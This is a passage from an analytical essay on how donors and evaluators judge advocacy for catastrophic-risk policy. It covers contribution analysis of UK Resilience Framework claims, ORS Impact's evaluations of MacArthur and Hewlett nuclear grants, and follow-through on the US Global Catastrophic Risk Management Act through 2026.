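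Other evaluators have added tools for comparing claims. Lemire and colleagues devised the Relevant Explanation Finder, a form for examining rival explanations one at a time. Thomas Delahais and Jacques Toulemonde proposed tables that record whether each piece of evidence confirms or refutes a link, and how strong it is. A table of this kind, using Mayne's levels of rigour, gives the following results for the British claims:

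| Claim | Evidence in favour | Evidence against, or missing | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineering academy helped to separate chronic risks | Officials commissioned its review and made the change it recommended | Officials already wanted to revise the method | Direct influence |
| The academy helped to make the register more open | It reviewed the method, and the University of Sheffield credits it | Officials had already favoured transparency | Minimal, with a plausible route |
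| The Lords committee helped to make the register more open | It questioned officials early, and criticised secrecy strongly | Officials had put transparency in their proposals before it reported | Minimal, with a plausible route |
| The Cambridge centre influenced any of the three changes | It sent detailed advice 15 months before the Framework | No public sign that officials used it | Minimal |
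| The Centre for Long-Term Resilience helped to lengthen the horizon | It advised ministries and wanted a longer horizon | Its dated request came after the decision and named a different period | Below minimal until earlier advice comes to light |

The objection is therefore only partly right. Almost every body that gave advice in time can pass if an evaluator accepts the minimal level, but only one claim in the table passes on the public record if the evaluator requires evidence that the advice changed what officials did. Evaluators can use Mayne's conditions to distinguish between claims when they apply them link by link.

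The stricter test favours organisations whose work leaves a public trail. The Royal Academy of Engineering did well partly because the government commissioned it and named it in the Framework. A think tank that gave officials confidential help with a draft may have had more influence but be unable to show it. An organisation that fails the test may therefore still have contributed, even though nobody has demonstrated it.

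Evaluators also lack the resources to examine every claim this way. Delahais and Toulemonde, who had several years of experience with the method, said they could not promise to analyze more than a few causal questions rigorously. Nielsen and Lemire reviewed 53 publications on contribution analysis and concluded that the field needed quality standards. Without such standards, two evaluators can follow the same six steps and demand very different amounts of evidence before they call something a contribution.

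For the UK Framework, an evaluator at the fifth step should start with the terms of reference the Cabinet Office gave the Royal Academy of Engineering in 2021. If the Cabinet Office was already asking how to lengthen the time horizon and publish more, officials had the ideas before the reviewers began. If it wasn't, the academy's full report and the Cabinet Office's reply to each recommendation would show what the reviewers added. The evaluator could then compare both documents with the advice the Centre for Long-Term Resilience sent to ministries before 2022 and with notes of the Lords committee's private conversations with ministers. The evaluator could also ask officials which responses to the call for evidence they had used.

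## What funders' evaluations found, with nuclear risk as the main case

Outsiders who study the US Act or the UK Framework have to rely mostly on published documents. A funder can learn more because it can ask its grantees for reports and hire researchers to interview them and the officials they tried to influence. Some donors have an organisation appraised before they give, to predict what it would do with the money, while others commission an evaluation during or after the grants to find out what was achieved.

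An appraisal helps a donor choose between organisations, so it should estimate how much more would happen with the grant than without it. An evaluation can help a board decide whether to continue a programme, but staff also use evaluations to improve it while it is running. For that purpose, they may care more about which officials still take grantees' calls than about whether grantees changed a decision three years ago. The consultancy ORS Impact had to serve both purposes when it evaluated the MacArthur Foundation's nuclear programme.

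### How the evaluators studied MacArthur's grants

The MacArthur Foundation expected the grantees in its programme to develop policy proposals, brief officials and keep rival governments talking, which would help to stabilise the nuclear regime by 2025. A stable regime would make it possible to negotiate an agreement by 2030 to stop producing highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the essential materials for nuclear weapons, and to eliminate existing stocks. After Donald Trump became president, the foundation's board put more money into protecting the regime but kept the same goals. The programme's 228 grants totalled $100.8 million.

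ORS Impact started work in November 2017 and gathered the evidence for its 2020 report from May 2019. The methods annex, the MacArthur Foundation's *Measurement Approaches*, describes these main sources:

| Source | What the evaluators collected | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Grantees | 87 interviews with 77 people, 90% of those they contacted | Grantees want to keep their funding |
| Fellows working in congressional offices at the foundation's expense | 14 interviews from 16 requests | Fellows want the fellowships to continue |
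| US and European officials | Interviews with 21 of the 40 they identified | Grantees had suggested most of them |
| Outside experts | Interviews with 24 of the 41 they identified | Some were former grantees |
| Survey of grantees, April 2020 | Answers from 53 of 118 on long-term results, and 12 of 35 on US weapons policy | Too few answers to support detailed findings |
| Language used in Congress | About 6,500 posts on nuclear subjects from more than 700 Twitter accounts, 2016 to 2019 | Members choose what to say in public |
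| Legislative scorecard | Votes and cosponsorships in six Congresses | No information about motives |

More than two thirds of the interviews (101 of 146) were with grantees and fellows, whose work the foundation was paying for. The evaluators judged some results on US weapons policy using only the survey, which just a third of the relevant grantees had answered.

The studies of Congress are a useful check because they include members who disagreed with the foundation's aims. The analytics company Protagonist sorted members' posts by the position each post took. Foreign Policy for America, which already published a scorecard of legislators, coded each bill as consistent or inconsistent with disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful use of nuclear technology, then calculated how often each member's decisions were consistent. Neither study could show why members acted as they did.

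In the Congress that began in 2019, senators who had hosted a fellow introduced 13 of the 15 nuclear bills in the Senate. But senators who already care about nuclear weapons are more likely to want a nuclear specialist in the office, so the fellowships may not have led to the bills. Gienapp and colleagues acknowledged that House members who had hosted fellows and introduced resolutions supporting the Non-Proliferation Treaty might have introduced them anyway. The evaluators had also identified members who had expressed interest in hosting a fellow. Comparing hosts with interested members who never got one would have been a better, though imperfect, test.

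### Credit for slowing a decline

Gienapp and colleagues graded gains using a scheme which the Democracy Fund, an American foundation, published and which they credited to Liz Ruedy. A palliative gain slows a decline, a stabilising gain keeps things as they are, and a transformative gain turns the trend in a better direction.

The grade describes the direction of events, not how much the advocates contributed. Suppose, as an invented example, that a country has 100 tons of plutonium, and advocates claim that its stock would have ended up 20 tons larger without them:

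| Grade | Stock at the end | Stock they say there would have been without them |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative | 80 tons | 100 tons |
| Stabilising | 100 tons | 120 tons |
| Palliative | 120 tons | 140 tons |

The claimed effect is 20 tons in every row, and it always depends on a figure that nobody observed. An evaluator can still investigate the transformative claim by asking who decided to reduce the stock, when and why. The palliative claim is harder to check because the stock went up, and the decision that would have raised it further was never made. Advocates could also make such a claim after almost any result. If the stock had risen to 135 tons, they could have said that it would otherwise have reached 155.

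Grantees' work on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was partly of this kind. The United States withdrew in 2018, and the foundation's grantees then tried to keep European governments committed. One grantee told the evaluators that a slow death for the agreement was better than a quick one. In 2020 the agreement was still technically in force, though barely. European governments had their own reasons to stay in an agreement they had helped negotiate, so crediting the grantees with its survival would require evidence that one of those governments had been about to leave.

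A claim to have stopped something is easier to test when the threat was specific. Gienapp and colleagues also reported that grantees had helped members of Congress block Senate bills that would have led to sanctions on Iran. An evaluator could find out how many senators supported each bill, when it lost support and whom the wavering senators had spoken to.

### Congress and unofficial diplomacy

Gienapp and colleagues listed the kind of gain each part of the programme sought. The work in Congress was meant to be transformative, but they graded the legislative action as mostly palliative or stabilising.

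Grantees did seem to supply some of the wording in legislation. One said of legislators, "they lift my language and write it into law". Another counted at least six of their organisation's longstanding goals in the House version of a defence authorisation bill. Evaluators could check both statements against dated drafts. A provision in the House version may still be removed before the bill becomes law, as the continuity report was from the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act.

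More attention from Congress did not always help the programme. The number of members who regularly discussed nuclear issues online rose from 17 in 2016 to 27 in 2019, but most of them took positions that did not support the regime. Nuclear subjects still made up less than 1% of members' public statements. Officials also told the evaluators that grantees sometimes misunderstood congressional timetables and what drives members' decisions.

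The evidence that diplomacy grants gained access is stronger than the evidence that they produced results. Grantees ran unofficial talks with Iranians, North Koreans and Russians when official contact was scarce. The US government sometimes supplied messages and questions for the other side, and a representative of US Strategic Command, which controls the country's nuclear forces, asked for one of the exchanges with Russia. These actions are better evidence than praise in an interview because they show that officials used the talks at the time. But the talks did not lead to more productive official negotiations with Russia or North Korea.

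### Four policy actions

The clearest wins that Gienapp and colleagues reported concerned particular countries' handling of nuclear material:

| Policy action | What grantees did | Who confirmed their part | Position in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure of a plutonium fuel plant in South Carolina | Argued against it and studied alternatives | Officials | Plant closed, plutonium still awaiting disposal |
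| US research on submarine fuel less suited to weapons | Made the technical case and proposed funding research as the first step | Congressional staff | Research under way, submarines still using highly enriched uranium |
| Statements by Japan on reducing its plutonium | Sought changes as a 1988 agreement with the US came up for renegotiation | Former US officials | Policy announced |
| Safer long-term storage in Finland | Helped the nuclear regulator to develop a tamper-proof record of buried material | No outside witness mentioned | Pilot under way |

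The evidence of the grantees' influence is strongest for the submarine decision. They had proposed that Congress pay for research, and Congress provided $5 million a year from 2016 and $10 million in 2019. Naval officials were resistant, so the proposal probably did not come from the Navy. Congressional staff also confirmed that the grantees had influenced the outcome, including legislation that Representative Jim Langevin introduced. An evaluator would still need to know whether Langevin had wanted the research before he heard from the grantees. The win is also small, because Congress can fund research for years without the Navy converting a submarine.

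The evidence from Japan is weaker, although the sequence of events suggests that a grantee may have had some influence. The grantee saw in 2015 that the agreement would soon be open to renegotiation and started pressing both governments. In 2018 the Japanese government acknowledged the need to reduce its stock, and its Atomic Energy Commission issued a more detailed policy that included some of the grantee's specific recommendations. However, the evaluators could not interview any officials from outside the United States and Europe, so they relied on former American officials, who could say what the US government had asked for but knew less about why the Japanese government agreed.

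### The plutonium plant in South Carolina

The closure of the South Carolina plant is the largest of the four wins and the hardest to attribute. In 2000 the United States agreed with Russia to dispose of 34 tons of plutonium left over from its weapons programme. The Department of Energy planned to immobilise half of it, which would make it hard to recover, and to turn the rest into mixed-oxide fuel for nuclear power stations. It began building a plant at Savannah River to make the fuel.

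Gienapp and colleagues report that by 2014 the expected cost of completing the project had grown from $1.5 billion to $30 billion, and that the department had already spent $4 billion. In 2017 Congress passed a defence authorisation act that allowed the Secretary of Energy to stop construction, with the department's agreement. The government officially closed the plant in 2018.

Grantees had argued against the plant through several administrations. They published research on the danger that someone might steal the plutonium or use it for weapons, and proposed other ways to dispose of it. They also met officials, wrote for the press and drew attention to the rising costs. The department had presented the plant as a way to turn swords into ploughshares, and the grantees explained why the process was not so simple. One reported being told that their work had helped to "make the intellectual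 case against MOX" (the fuel). Officials the evaluators interviewed agreed that advocacy groups had shaped the debate.

Cost is the obvious rival explanation. A twentyfold increase could turn a government against almost any building project, whatever its views on nuclear proliferation. The department also had its own accountants and engineers, so it did not need an advocacy group to learn that the plant was late and expensive.

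The politics also suggest that cost mattered more than the grantees' arguments about proliferation. The plant closed under the Trump administration, which Gienapp and colleagues described as more resistant than its predecessor to the policies the foundation favoured. The defence authorisation act for 2019 then included money to make plutonium cores for bombs at the same site. An administration that had closed the plant to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons would have been unlikely to support making bomb cores there. It may also have ended the fuel project because it wanted the site for weapons work.

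The grantees could have made the plant easier to close. The agreement with Russia obliged the government to dispose of the plutonium, so officials needed another method before they could abandon the plant, and grantees had studied several. The high cost and a credible alternative could together have been enough to close the plant (a "sufficient package" in contribution analysis). But the department had been planning to immobilise half of the plutonium since 2000, so it may not have needed outsiders to suggest another method. The department's internal comparisons of disposal methods would show whether it used the grantees' research.

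The grantees' influence is also distinct from that of the foundation's programme. The first grants that the evaluators counted date from October 2014, when the cost had already reached $30 billion and the grantees had been making their case for years. Even if their work was essential, most of it may have happened without this money, though many of them had received earlier grants from the foundation. The evidence supports the claim that grantees strengthened the case against the plant and possibly brought its closure forward. It gives little reason to think that the government would have finished building the plant without them.

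### Why the evaluators saw no path to the main goal

The evaluators used "line of sight" to mean a clear likelihood that progress so far would lead to the programme's later goals. They found good evidence for the first stage, since grantees had produced credible proposals and officials had paid attention. But they could not see how this progress would stabilise the regime by 2025.

Only two of the four measures used to judge the regime's stability had held steady, the number of nuclear-armed countries and the number of weapons. The other two had worsened: the United States had left several agreements, and political leaders called the regime unstable. Prospects for a worldwide agreement on nuclear material looked even poorer, because a proposed treaty to end its production had stalled at the United Nations.

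Gienapp and colleagues offered several possible reasons. Political conditions were difficult, and the evaluators' data may have been too limited to show the programme's effects. The theory of change may also have rested on a wrong assumption, that advice and dialogue would be enough to change heads of government's decisions. Grantees worked on many different subjects and seldom coordinated closely, and several had known little about the foundation's strategy when they received their grants.

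The difference between these reasons matters to a donor because the same work might succeed under another president if politics was the main obstacle, but a friendlier president would not be enough if the theory was wrong. The evaluators could not tell which reason mattered most, because they had only one period and one set of political conditions to study.

### How the foundation described the findings

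The foundation published the full report and its annexes, including the unfavourable verdict, so readers can compare the evaluators' text with the foundation's later accounts of it. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, who worked on the programme at the foundation, wrote one of these accounts just before the Biden administration began.

| Subject | The evaluators' report | The foundation's account |
|---|---|---|
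| Nuclear material | A few national gains, but no link between the grants and world stocks | Grantees contributed to "incremental decreases" around the world (MacArthur Foundation) |
| Number of weapons | Little change, and no link to the grants | Little change, with no mention of the missing link (MacArthur Foundation) |
| Who received the proposals | Senior congressional staff and "other offices within the Administration" | Senior staff in Congress and the White House (Chang and colleagues) |
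| Why progress was limited | Politics, weak data or gaps in the theory of change | Success is "only possible with the right political conditions" (Chang and colleagues) |

The claim about nuclear material is furthest from the evidence. Gienapp and colleagues reproduced estimates that the world had 1,370 tons of highly enriched uranium in 2015 and 1,315 tons in 2019. Both estimates had a margin of error well over 100 tons, so the fall may not be real. The evaluators attributed changes in the total mainly to American and Russian disposal of surplus material. Plutonium rose slightly, from 505 to 520 tons.

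The foundation's accounts are also hard to reconcile. Chang and colleagues wrote that grantees had had a "deep and critical impact on the nuclear field", but that the Trump administration's actions had made it "impossible to reduce nuclear risk in recent years". The MacArthur Foundation later said the same evaluation had found a significant impact towards reducing that risk. Both could be true if the grantees had kept the risk lower than it would otherwise have been, but showing this would require evidence about what would have happened without them.

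People can also exaggerate the negative findings. The MacArthur Foundation called applying the findings more widely, such as to the nuclear field as a whole, "a misuse of this report". The warning is sound, even though a foundation has reason to discourage criticism of its grantees. The evaluators asked whether one set of grants was on course to meet two ambitious goals by fixed dates. A group could have failed to bring a worldwide treaty closer and still have done valuable work on preventing an accidental launch. For the same reason, the foundation's successes in Congress do not show that advocates it did not fund were effective.

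### The same evaluators on Hewlett's programme

ORS Impact had already evaluated another foundation's nuclear grants and reached a much more positive conclusion. The Hewlett Foundation made 128 grants worth $24.7 million over seven years, ending in 2014. *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015) credited the initiative with a more effective campaign for the New START treaty, better rules for the nuclear industry, and new ideas and expertise, including in Turkey and Brazil.

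Part of the difference comes from what the evaluators asked. Hewlett's evaluators asked where the foundation had made a difference and where meaningful progress had occurred. They deliberately did not focus on policy wins or a simple verdict of success or failure. Hewlett had set more than 100 policy targets, and the evaluators thought the targets had drawn attention away from smaller gains such as better relationships with decision-makers. MacArthur's evaluators had to judge progress against fixed goals for 2025 and 2030. A programme with modest achievements would look much better under the questions used for Hewlett than when measured against goals like MacArthur's.

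New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, was the most important win claimed. Hewlett paid the Ploughshares Fund to coordinate the campaign for it, and paid for advocacy and communications training. Interviewees said passage in 2010 had been far from certain. ORS Impact called the new campaign structure a key factor but doubted that Hewlett's work was the sole cause. President Obama had also made nuclear security a priority, and his administration wanted the treaty. The evaluators interviewed 15 grantees, seven advisers and foundation staff, four people from other funders, and nine experts and leaders in the field. They did not report interviewing any of the undecided senators, who could have said whether the campaign changed their votes.

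Hewlett's part in the Nuclear Vendors Code of Conduct is easier to establish. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, one of Hewlett's main grantees, worked with companies that sell nuclear power plants to agree on common principles for safety and non-proliferation. Carnegie convened the negotiations, so it plainly contributed to the result. However, the code was adopted by companies rather than governments, so it is little evidence about influence over governments.

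Some of the interviews may have been biased towards good news. Grantees at first described work on US–China relations and within NATO as stalled or unsuccessful. When the evaluators questioned them further, they mentioned less visible progress, such as more of a shared language for discussing nuclear security. Follow-up questions can uncover real gains that people overlook, but the evaluators would need to question the reported successes just as hard to find out whether any were overstated.

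Reports from grantees had a similar weakness. Hewlett's staff judged from these reports that more than 80% of the grants had met their targets, but ORS Impact questioned how candid the reports were, because grantees who admitted failure could have lost later funding.

The MacArthur evaluation also casts some doubt on how long Hewlett's main achievement lasted. In 2015, interviewees had said that the spirit and structure of the New START campaign were still in place. Five years later, Gienapp and colleagues found that nuclear groups did not usually coordinate deliberately and had few ways to organise it. The two evaluations covered different sets of grantees, and Hewlett had stopped paying for coordination by then. Even so, a donor who had counted the campaign structure as a permanent gain would have overvalued it.

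### MacArthur's last grants

ORS Impact also evaluated the 52 grants in the MacArthur Foundation's final round, from 2021 to 2023. The grants were meant to leave the field stronger, so the evaluators mostly looked at organisations and research rather than government decisions.

The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) draws mainly on 62 interviews, 32 with grantees and 30 with other people. This is a better balance than in 2020. The evaluators found good progress on supporting established organisations, mixed progress on bringing in new people, and some progress on both rethinking deterrence and managing the security risks of new nuclear power. ("Some" ranked below "mixed" on their four-point scale.)

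These ratings are not evidence of policy influence. For example, nearly half of the established organisations had found some replacement funding, which shows only that other donors valued them. Meanwhile, US nuclear policy was moving away from arms control and towards building up weapons. The evaluators rated the organisations' progress without having to show that the organisations had slowed this change.

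MacArthur ended the programme earlier than planned, after its review in late 2020. The review drew on more than the evaluators' report, so the timing does not show that their verdict caused the decision. Donors who want to know whether nuclear advocacy works should read the evaluation itself rather than treat the foundation's departure as further evidence.

### Appraising a think tank before giving

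A donor appraising an advocacy group usually starts with its record, and so has the same difficulty as an evaluator in telling whether the group influenced past decisions. The donor also has to predict whether the group could do so again and whether more money would help.

Founders Pledge's profile of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, for example, claims that the think tank played a part in the strategies on defence AI and biological security. The copy in Longterm Wiki supports this with links to official pages and to the think tank's own responses. For these two claims, Founders Pledge does not name any official who confirmed the think tank's part, or estimate how much less likely the commitments would have been without it. Readers also can't tell what any independent referee said about the claims.

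Longterm Wiki calls the profile "an independent evaluation" of the think tank's effectiveness. Founders Pledge is independent of the think tank, but it recommends the group to donors and has funded it. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* describes its grantees as organisations it has vetted and funded for their "potential to create outsized impact". An appraisal should assess potential, but a group can have great potential without having changed any policy yet, so it would be a mistake to cite the recommendation later as proof of past influence.

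An estimate of effect would make the forecast easier to check and criticise. Suppose a donor thinks a $100,000 grant would raise the chance of a stronger national risk assessment from 20% to 25%. The expected cost of securing the change is then $100,000 divided by 0.05, or $2 million. If the true increase is one percentage point, the cost is $10 million. Neither figure would be reliable, but together they would show the donor something that a list of strategies the group had advised on would not, which is that the recommendation depended on a small difference in probability that nobody had measured.

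### Judging the advocates instead of the campaign

Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argued in 2011 that funders should judge advocates by their skill over time, not by the results of single campaigns. The reason is that luck has a large effect on any one result. A capable group may lose because an election goes the wrong way, and a careless one may win because a minister already agreed with it, so a funder who rewards only wins will sometimes keep the wrong group. Rewarding only wins may also push groups towards campaigns that would succeed without them.

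The nuclear evaluations support part of this argument. Gienapp and colleagues found that grantees could use political openings but could not reliably create them or keep them from closing. If so, a funder should want groups that are ready when an opening comes, even if they have little to show for the years before. Hewlett's grantees also valued money they could spend as they chose, because it let them respond to unforeseen opportunities.

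But skill is difficult to observe, and a record of wins reveals it very slowly. Suppose skilled groups win 30% of their campaigns and ordinary groups win 20%, and a funder thinks a new group is equally likely to be either. If the group wins three of its first ten campaigns, the likelihood ratio is

(0.3/0.2)³ × (0.7/0.8)⁷ = 1.3

which raises the chance that it is skilled only from 50% to 57%. If it went on winning at the same rate, the funder would need about 105 campaigns to be 95% confident. Most advocacy groups will never run so many.

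The main objection to judging skill is that funders who cannot wait that long are likely to rely on reputation. Officials and other funders may respect a group because it is good at changing policy, or because it is well known, agreeable or already well funded. Gienapp and colleagues wrote that grantees' reputations and long tenure had helped them to reach officials. A grant that keeps an organisation going for ten years therefore helps to create the reputation that justifies the next grant. ORS Impact's interviewees for the MacArthur Foundation's final evaluation said that the same people had led the field for decades and that newcomers found it hard to establish themselves. The leaders may have been the most skilled people available, but their long careers do not prove it.

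A funder can rely less on reputation by looking at how advocates work. It could ask a group to predict which officials will decide a question and what would change their minds, then compare the predictions with what happened. It could also read the group's advice from before the decision, or check whether the group dropped a plan when circumstances changed. These checks test a group's knowledge and judgement even if it hasn't caused a win. But a group could pass all of them and still have little influence, because understanding a decision is easier than changing it.

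### Evaluators who depend on the funder

ORS Impact depended on a small group of foundations whose programmes it judged, so it had an interest in staying on good terms with them. In 2014 it helped to assess nuclear communications for MacArthur, Hewlett and two other foundations, and it evaluated Hewlett's nuclear grants before working on MacArthur's from 2017 to 2024.

The foundation's staff also reviewed the questions for the 2020 evaluation, had a say in whom the evaluators interviewed, and commented on early findings. This is useful because staff know the field and can correct factual mistakes. But according to the MacArthur Foundation, the programme team preferred to leave some grantees out of the interviews, in some cases because their grants had recently ended or soon would. Those grantees may have been among the most candid, because they had less reason to please the foundation.

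ORS Impact's unfavourable verdict is some evidence that it kept its independence, because the client was paying for the work and might not have wanted bad news. Readers can therefore put more trust in its finding that there was no clear path to the 2030 goal than in its praise for grantees' proposals.

Dependence can also affect an evaluation without anyone suppressing a finding. The ORS Impact team argued in their report to Hewlett that evaluators of advocacy should be thought partners who help clients learn, rather than outside judges. They took a similar approach for MacArthur, and wrote that it was challenging to isolate objectively what a particular set of grants had contributed. Such a partner may give staff better advice than a judge would, but has less reason to spend months finding out whether the Department of Energy would have closed the South Carolina plant on cost alone.

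## What happened after adoption

A group can deserve credit for the text of a law and still have changed very little, because officials may never do what the law requires, or may do it only on paper. The policy-years used earlier to value a campaign don't account for this, since they include years in which nobody acts on the law. If an advocate brought the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act forward by a year, but no department planned anything differently in that year, the campaign would be credited with one policy-year even though it hadn't improved preparedness.

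Adoption can lead to three further results, and each needs its own evidence:

| Result | Evidence that would show it | What could mislead an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Officials produced the required documents | Dated reports and plans, compared with the contents the law asked for | A contractor's study that people take for the government's own report |
| Budgets, staff or plans changed | Spending, posts, revised plans and exercises, before and after | Old work under a new name |
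| The risk fell | Estimates of the chance and severity of a catastrophe with and without the measure | Years without a catastrophe, which were likely anyway |

An agency can produce every document on time and still leave its budget, staff and plans unchanged. It can also change its plans without lowering the risk, for example if the planners misjudge which supplies would run out first.

### Why nobody sees the risk fall

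A city can check whether a new road layout reduced accidents because accidents happen every year, but most global catastrophes are too rare for such a check. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) estimates that an asteroid about 30 metres across, big enough to devastate a city, arrives roughly once a century. Suppose a programme to find and deflect such asteroids halves the yearly chance of a strike from 1% to 0.5%. Ten years without a strike are 95% likely if the programme works and 90% likely if it does nothing, a likelihood ratio of only 1.05. It would take almost 600 years without a strike to reach a ratio of 20, which is roughly as strong as the evidence from an email in which a staff member thanks a think tank for a clause. For asteroids of 300 metres, which arrive about once in 100,000 years, it would take about 600,000 years.

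Evaluators therefore have to estimate the change in risk with models, which are better for some hazards than for others. For asteroids, scientists have a geological record of past impacts and telescopes that track nearby objects. For nuclear war, Willis and colleagues found estimates of the chance this century that ranged from negligible to more than 80%. With estimates that far apart, evaluators could not tell whether a measure had lowered the chance by one percentage point. For AI, they found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling.

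The underlying risk also changes for other reasons. Willis and colleagues concluded that overall global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade, though the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes should stay level or fall. Overall risk could therefore rise even if the Act helped. Evaluators can instead look at capacities that should matter in a disaster, such as how quickly an agency delivers food during an exercise, but they must then assume that a real disaster would resemble the exercise.

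### What the Act requires, and by when

The sections of the Act in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, together with the notes printed alongside them, set out six duties:

| Duty | Who is responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk | Secretary of Homeland Security and head of FEMA | None of its own |
| Send the assessment to four committees of Congress | Secretary, with the head of FEMA | 23 December 2023, then every ten years |
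| Add an annex with a strategy for protecting civilians to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan | Secretary, with the head of FEMA and other agencies | None |
| Test the strategy in a national exercise | Head of FEMA | One year after the annex |
| Recommend further actions and powers to Congress | Secretary, with the head of FEMA and other agencies | None |
| Report to Congress on the strategy and the exercise | Secretary, with the head of FEMA | One year after the exercise |

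The annex matters most for preparedness, but Congress set no deadline for it. The exercise is due within a year after officials add the annex, so it never comes due if they don't add one. The last report is due within a year after the exercise.

A Federal Interagency Operational Plan sets out how federal agencies work together on one part of emergency management. FEMA's *Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan*, for example, covers incidents that need a response from several agencies. Under the U.S. Code, planners writing the strategy in the new annex must assume that power, water, transport, communications and health care may have failed, and that state and local governments are largely unable to function. They must describe how they would alert the public when the threat is high, and how they would increase domestic supplies of basic goods beforehand. Much of this would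 require money, which these sections of the Act do not provide.

### What RAND produced

The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA asked the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which RAND runs for the department, to help with the assessment. RAND announced the result in its newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* on 31 October 2024, ten months after the department's report was due to Congress.

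Willis and colleagues searched databases for unclassified research and summarised its findings on six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. For each hazard, they described the causes, the probable trend over ten years, the ways to reduce the danger and, where they could, the likelihood and consequences. For example, they found many existing ways to slow climate change but no credible way to prevent a supereruption.

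The study by Willis and colleagues covers less than the Act asks the department to report. Congress wanted experts to estimate the cumulative risk from all threats over the next 30 years and to list those threats comprehensively, including very unlikely ones. Willis and colleagues do not include a cumulative estimate among their listed tasks, and they explain why they did not focus on probabilities. They also kept to the kinds of hazard that the Act gives as examples, and narrowed its category of emerging technologies mostly to AI. These choices were defensible, since a single figure combining supervolcanoes with AI might have looked more precise than it was, but they left the department with work to do before it could fully meet the Act's requirements.

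RAND published its assessment itself, though Pielke wrote in November 2024 that the Department of Homeland Security had published it. The text includes a disclaimer that its results do not necessarily reflect the department's opinion or policy.

Willis and colleagues recommended, among other things, that the United States expand federally funded research on these risks and make plans where the evidence is good enough to support them. An evaluator could check agency budgets for the expanded research. The recommendation on planning could work against the annex, because an official who did not want to plan for a catastrophe involving AI could truthfully say that the evidence was still poor. Willis and colleagues partly anticipated this by also advising governments to adapt their planning to uncertainties that research cannot resolve.

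### The department and FEMA by late 2026

Founders Pledge states that RAND's assessment formed the basis for the department's own report to Congress, which implies that the department wrote one. A brief web search in October 2026 found no official record that the department had delivered that report, that anyone had added the annex to a plan, or that FEMA had held the exercise. This is only weak evidence that these things did not happen, because departments often send reports to committees without publishing them and may restrict access to parts of an emergency plan. Staff of the four committees could say whether the report arrived, and the contents pages of the current interagency plans would show whether any of them includes the annex.

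FEMA was in a poor position to take on new work during this period. In January 2025, on the fourth day of his second term, President Trump set up a council to review the whole agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act of 2025* (2026) reports that the Secretary of Homeland Security told the council's first public meeting that the president wanted to eliminate FEMA "as it exists today". The council was due to report in October 2025. In March 2026 it had still not held its final meeting, and a shutdown of the department had left the report's release uncertain, according to Bloomberg Government's *DHS Shutdown Puts High-Profile Report on FEMA in Limbo* (2026). The council released the report on 7 May.

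Meanwhile, FEMA lost many of the people who might have written the annex. Congress's auditors reported in GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026) that the agency averaged about 25,134 staff in the 2025 fiscal year and that more than 4,300 left, over a sixth of the total. They also found that FEMA had made the cuts without workforce planning. According to Inside Climate News' *FEMA Downsizing Exacerbates Longstanding Problems, Imperils Disaster Response, Federal Watchdog Says*, the agency still had no confirmed head in August 2026, and the department told the auditors it would wait for one before acting on their recommendations. A FEMA spokesperson replied that experienced people filled every post, some in an acting capacity, and that the agency was ready for hurricane season.

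The upheaval does not fully explain the missing results. The department's report was due more than a year before Trump returned to office, and after the Act became law, officials had just over two years under President Biden to start on the annex. Anyone who blames the cuts would have to show that the work was on course before January 2025.

Congress may also change who is responsible for the work. In September 2025, a House committee voted 57 to 3 for a bill that would make FEMA independent of the Department of Homeland Security. The 2022 Act gives most of its duties to the Secretary of Homeland Security and tells the Secretary to coordinate with the head of FEMA. If the bill passes, the two officials would work for different agencies, and neither may end up responsible for the annex.

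### A summit before the publication

Founders Pledge notes that RAND published its assessment after Global Shield's summit in September 2024, but the Act had already required the assessment, and the timing counts against a large effect. RAND published within two months of the summit, and the study had to go through peer review first. The department probably placed the task order for the work (70RSAT23FR0000099) by 30 September 2023, about a year before the summit, because the two digits after the office code in federal contract numbers normally give the fiscal year. Willis and colleagues do not mention Global Shield in their acknowledgements, although they thank many unnamed people.

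Global Shield could have helped in less visible ways. Its staff may have pressed the department to commission the study in 2023, or the prospect of facing members of Congress at the summit may have encouraged officials to finish it. The summit might also have affected later duties. If a member of Congress who attended it then wrote to the department about the overdue report, or asked for money for the annex, that letter or request would be much better evidence than the date of RAND's publication.

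If the Act would not have passed without lobbying, RAND's study probably would not have happened without it either, since the department had no other evident reason to order a review of these six hazards together. A funder that supported both the campaign for the Act and the later summit could count the study only once.

### The review of continuity plans

Founders Pledge also claims that Global Shield "worked with Congress to mandate" a review of whether continuity of operations plans are adequate. Founders Pledge does not mention continuity of government, a related but separate subject that covers keeping the presidency, Congress and the courts functioning.

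*Senate Report 117-254* describes an early version of the bill that became the Act, which would have required a report on both kinds of plan, but Congress dropped that requirement. If Global Shield later persuaded Congress to order a review of the operations plans, it restored part of what the Act's supporters had lost. That would be a more impressive achievement than the summit, because the evidence from 2022 suggests that Congress would not have ordered the review by default.

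Founders Pledge gives no law, section or date for the mandate, and a few web searches did not find its text, so the claim is unverified, though it may be true. Global Shield could settle the first part of the claim by naming the provision. An evaluator would then want to know whether the provision is binding law or only an instruction in a committee report, which agencies usually follow but don't have to. The wording should also be treated cautiously as evidence of advocates' influence, since anyone in Congress could have taken the idea from the abandoned 2022 bill without an advocate's help.

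Even a binding mandate would only be an adoption and would not yet have produced results. Founders Pledge says the current plans are outdated and need major revision. Agencies could leave the plans unchanged even if reviewers fully agreed with that assessment.

### British commitments after a change of government

A change of government provided a clearer test of whether the UK commitments would last. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had welcomed the 2023 update to the Resilience Framework, but the ministers who published that update had also published the framework, so they had reason to report progress. Labour won the general election in July 2024, and the new ministers had no political reason to protect their predecessors' document. A year later they published their own Resilience Action Plan.

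| Change that advocates had wanted | Position under the new government |
|---|---|
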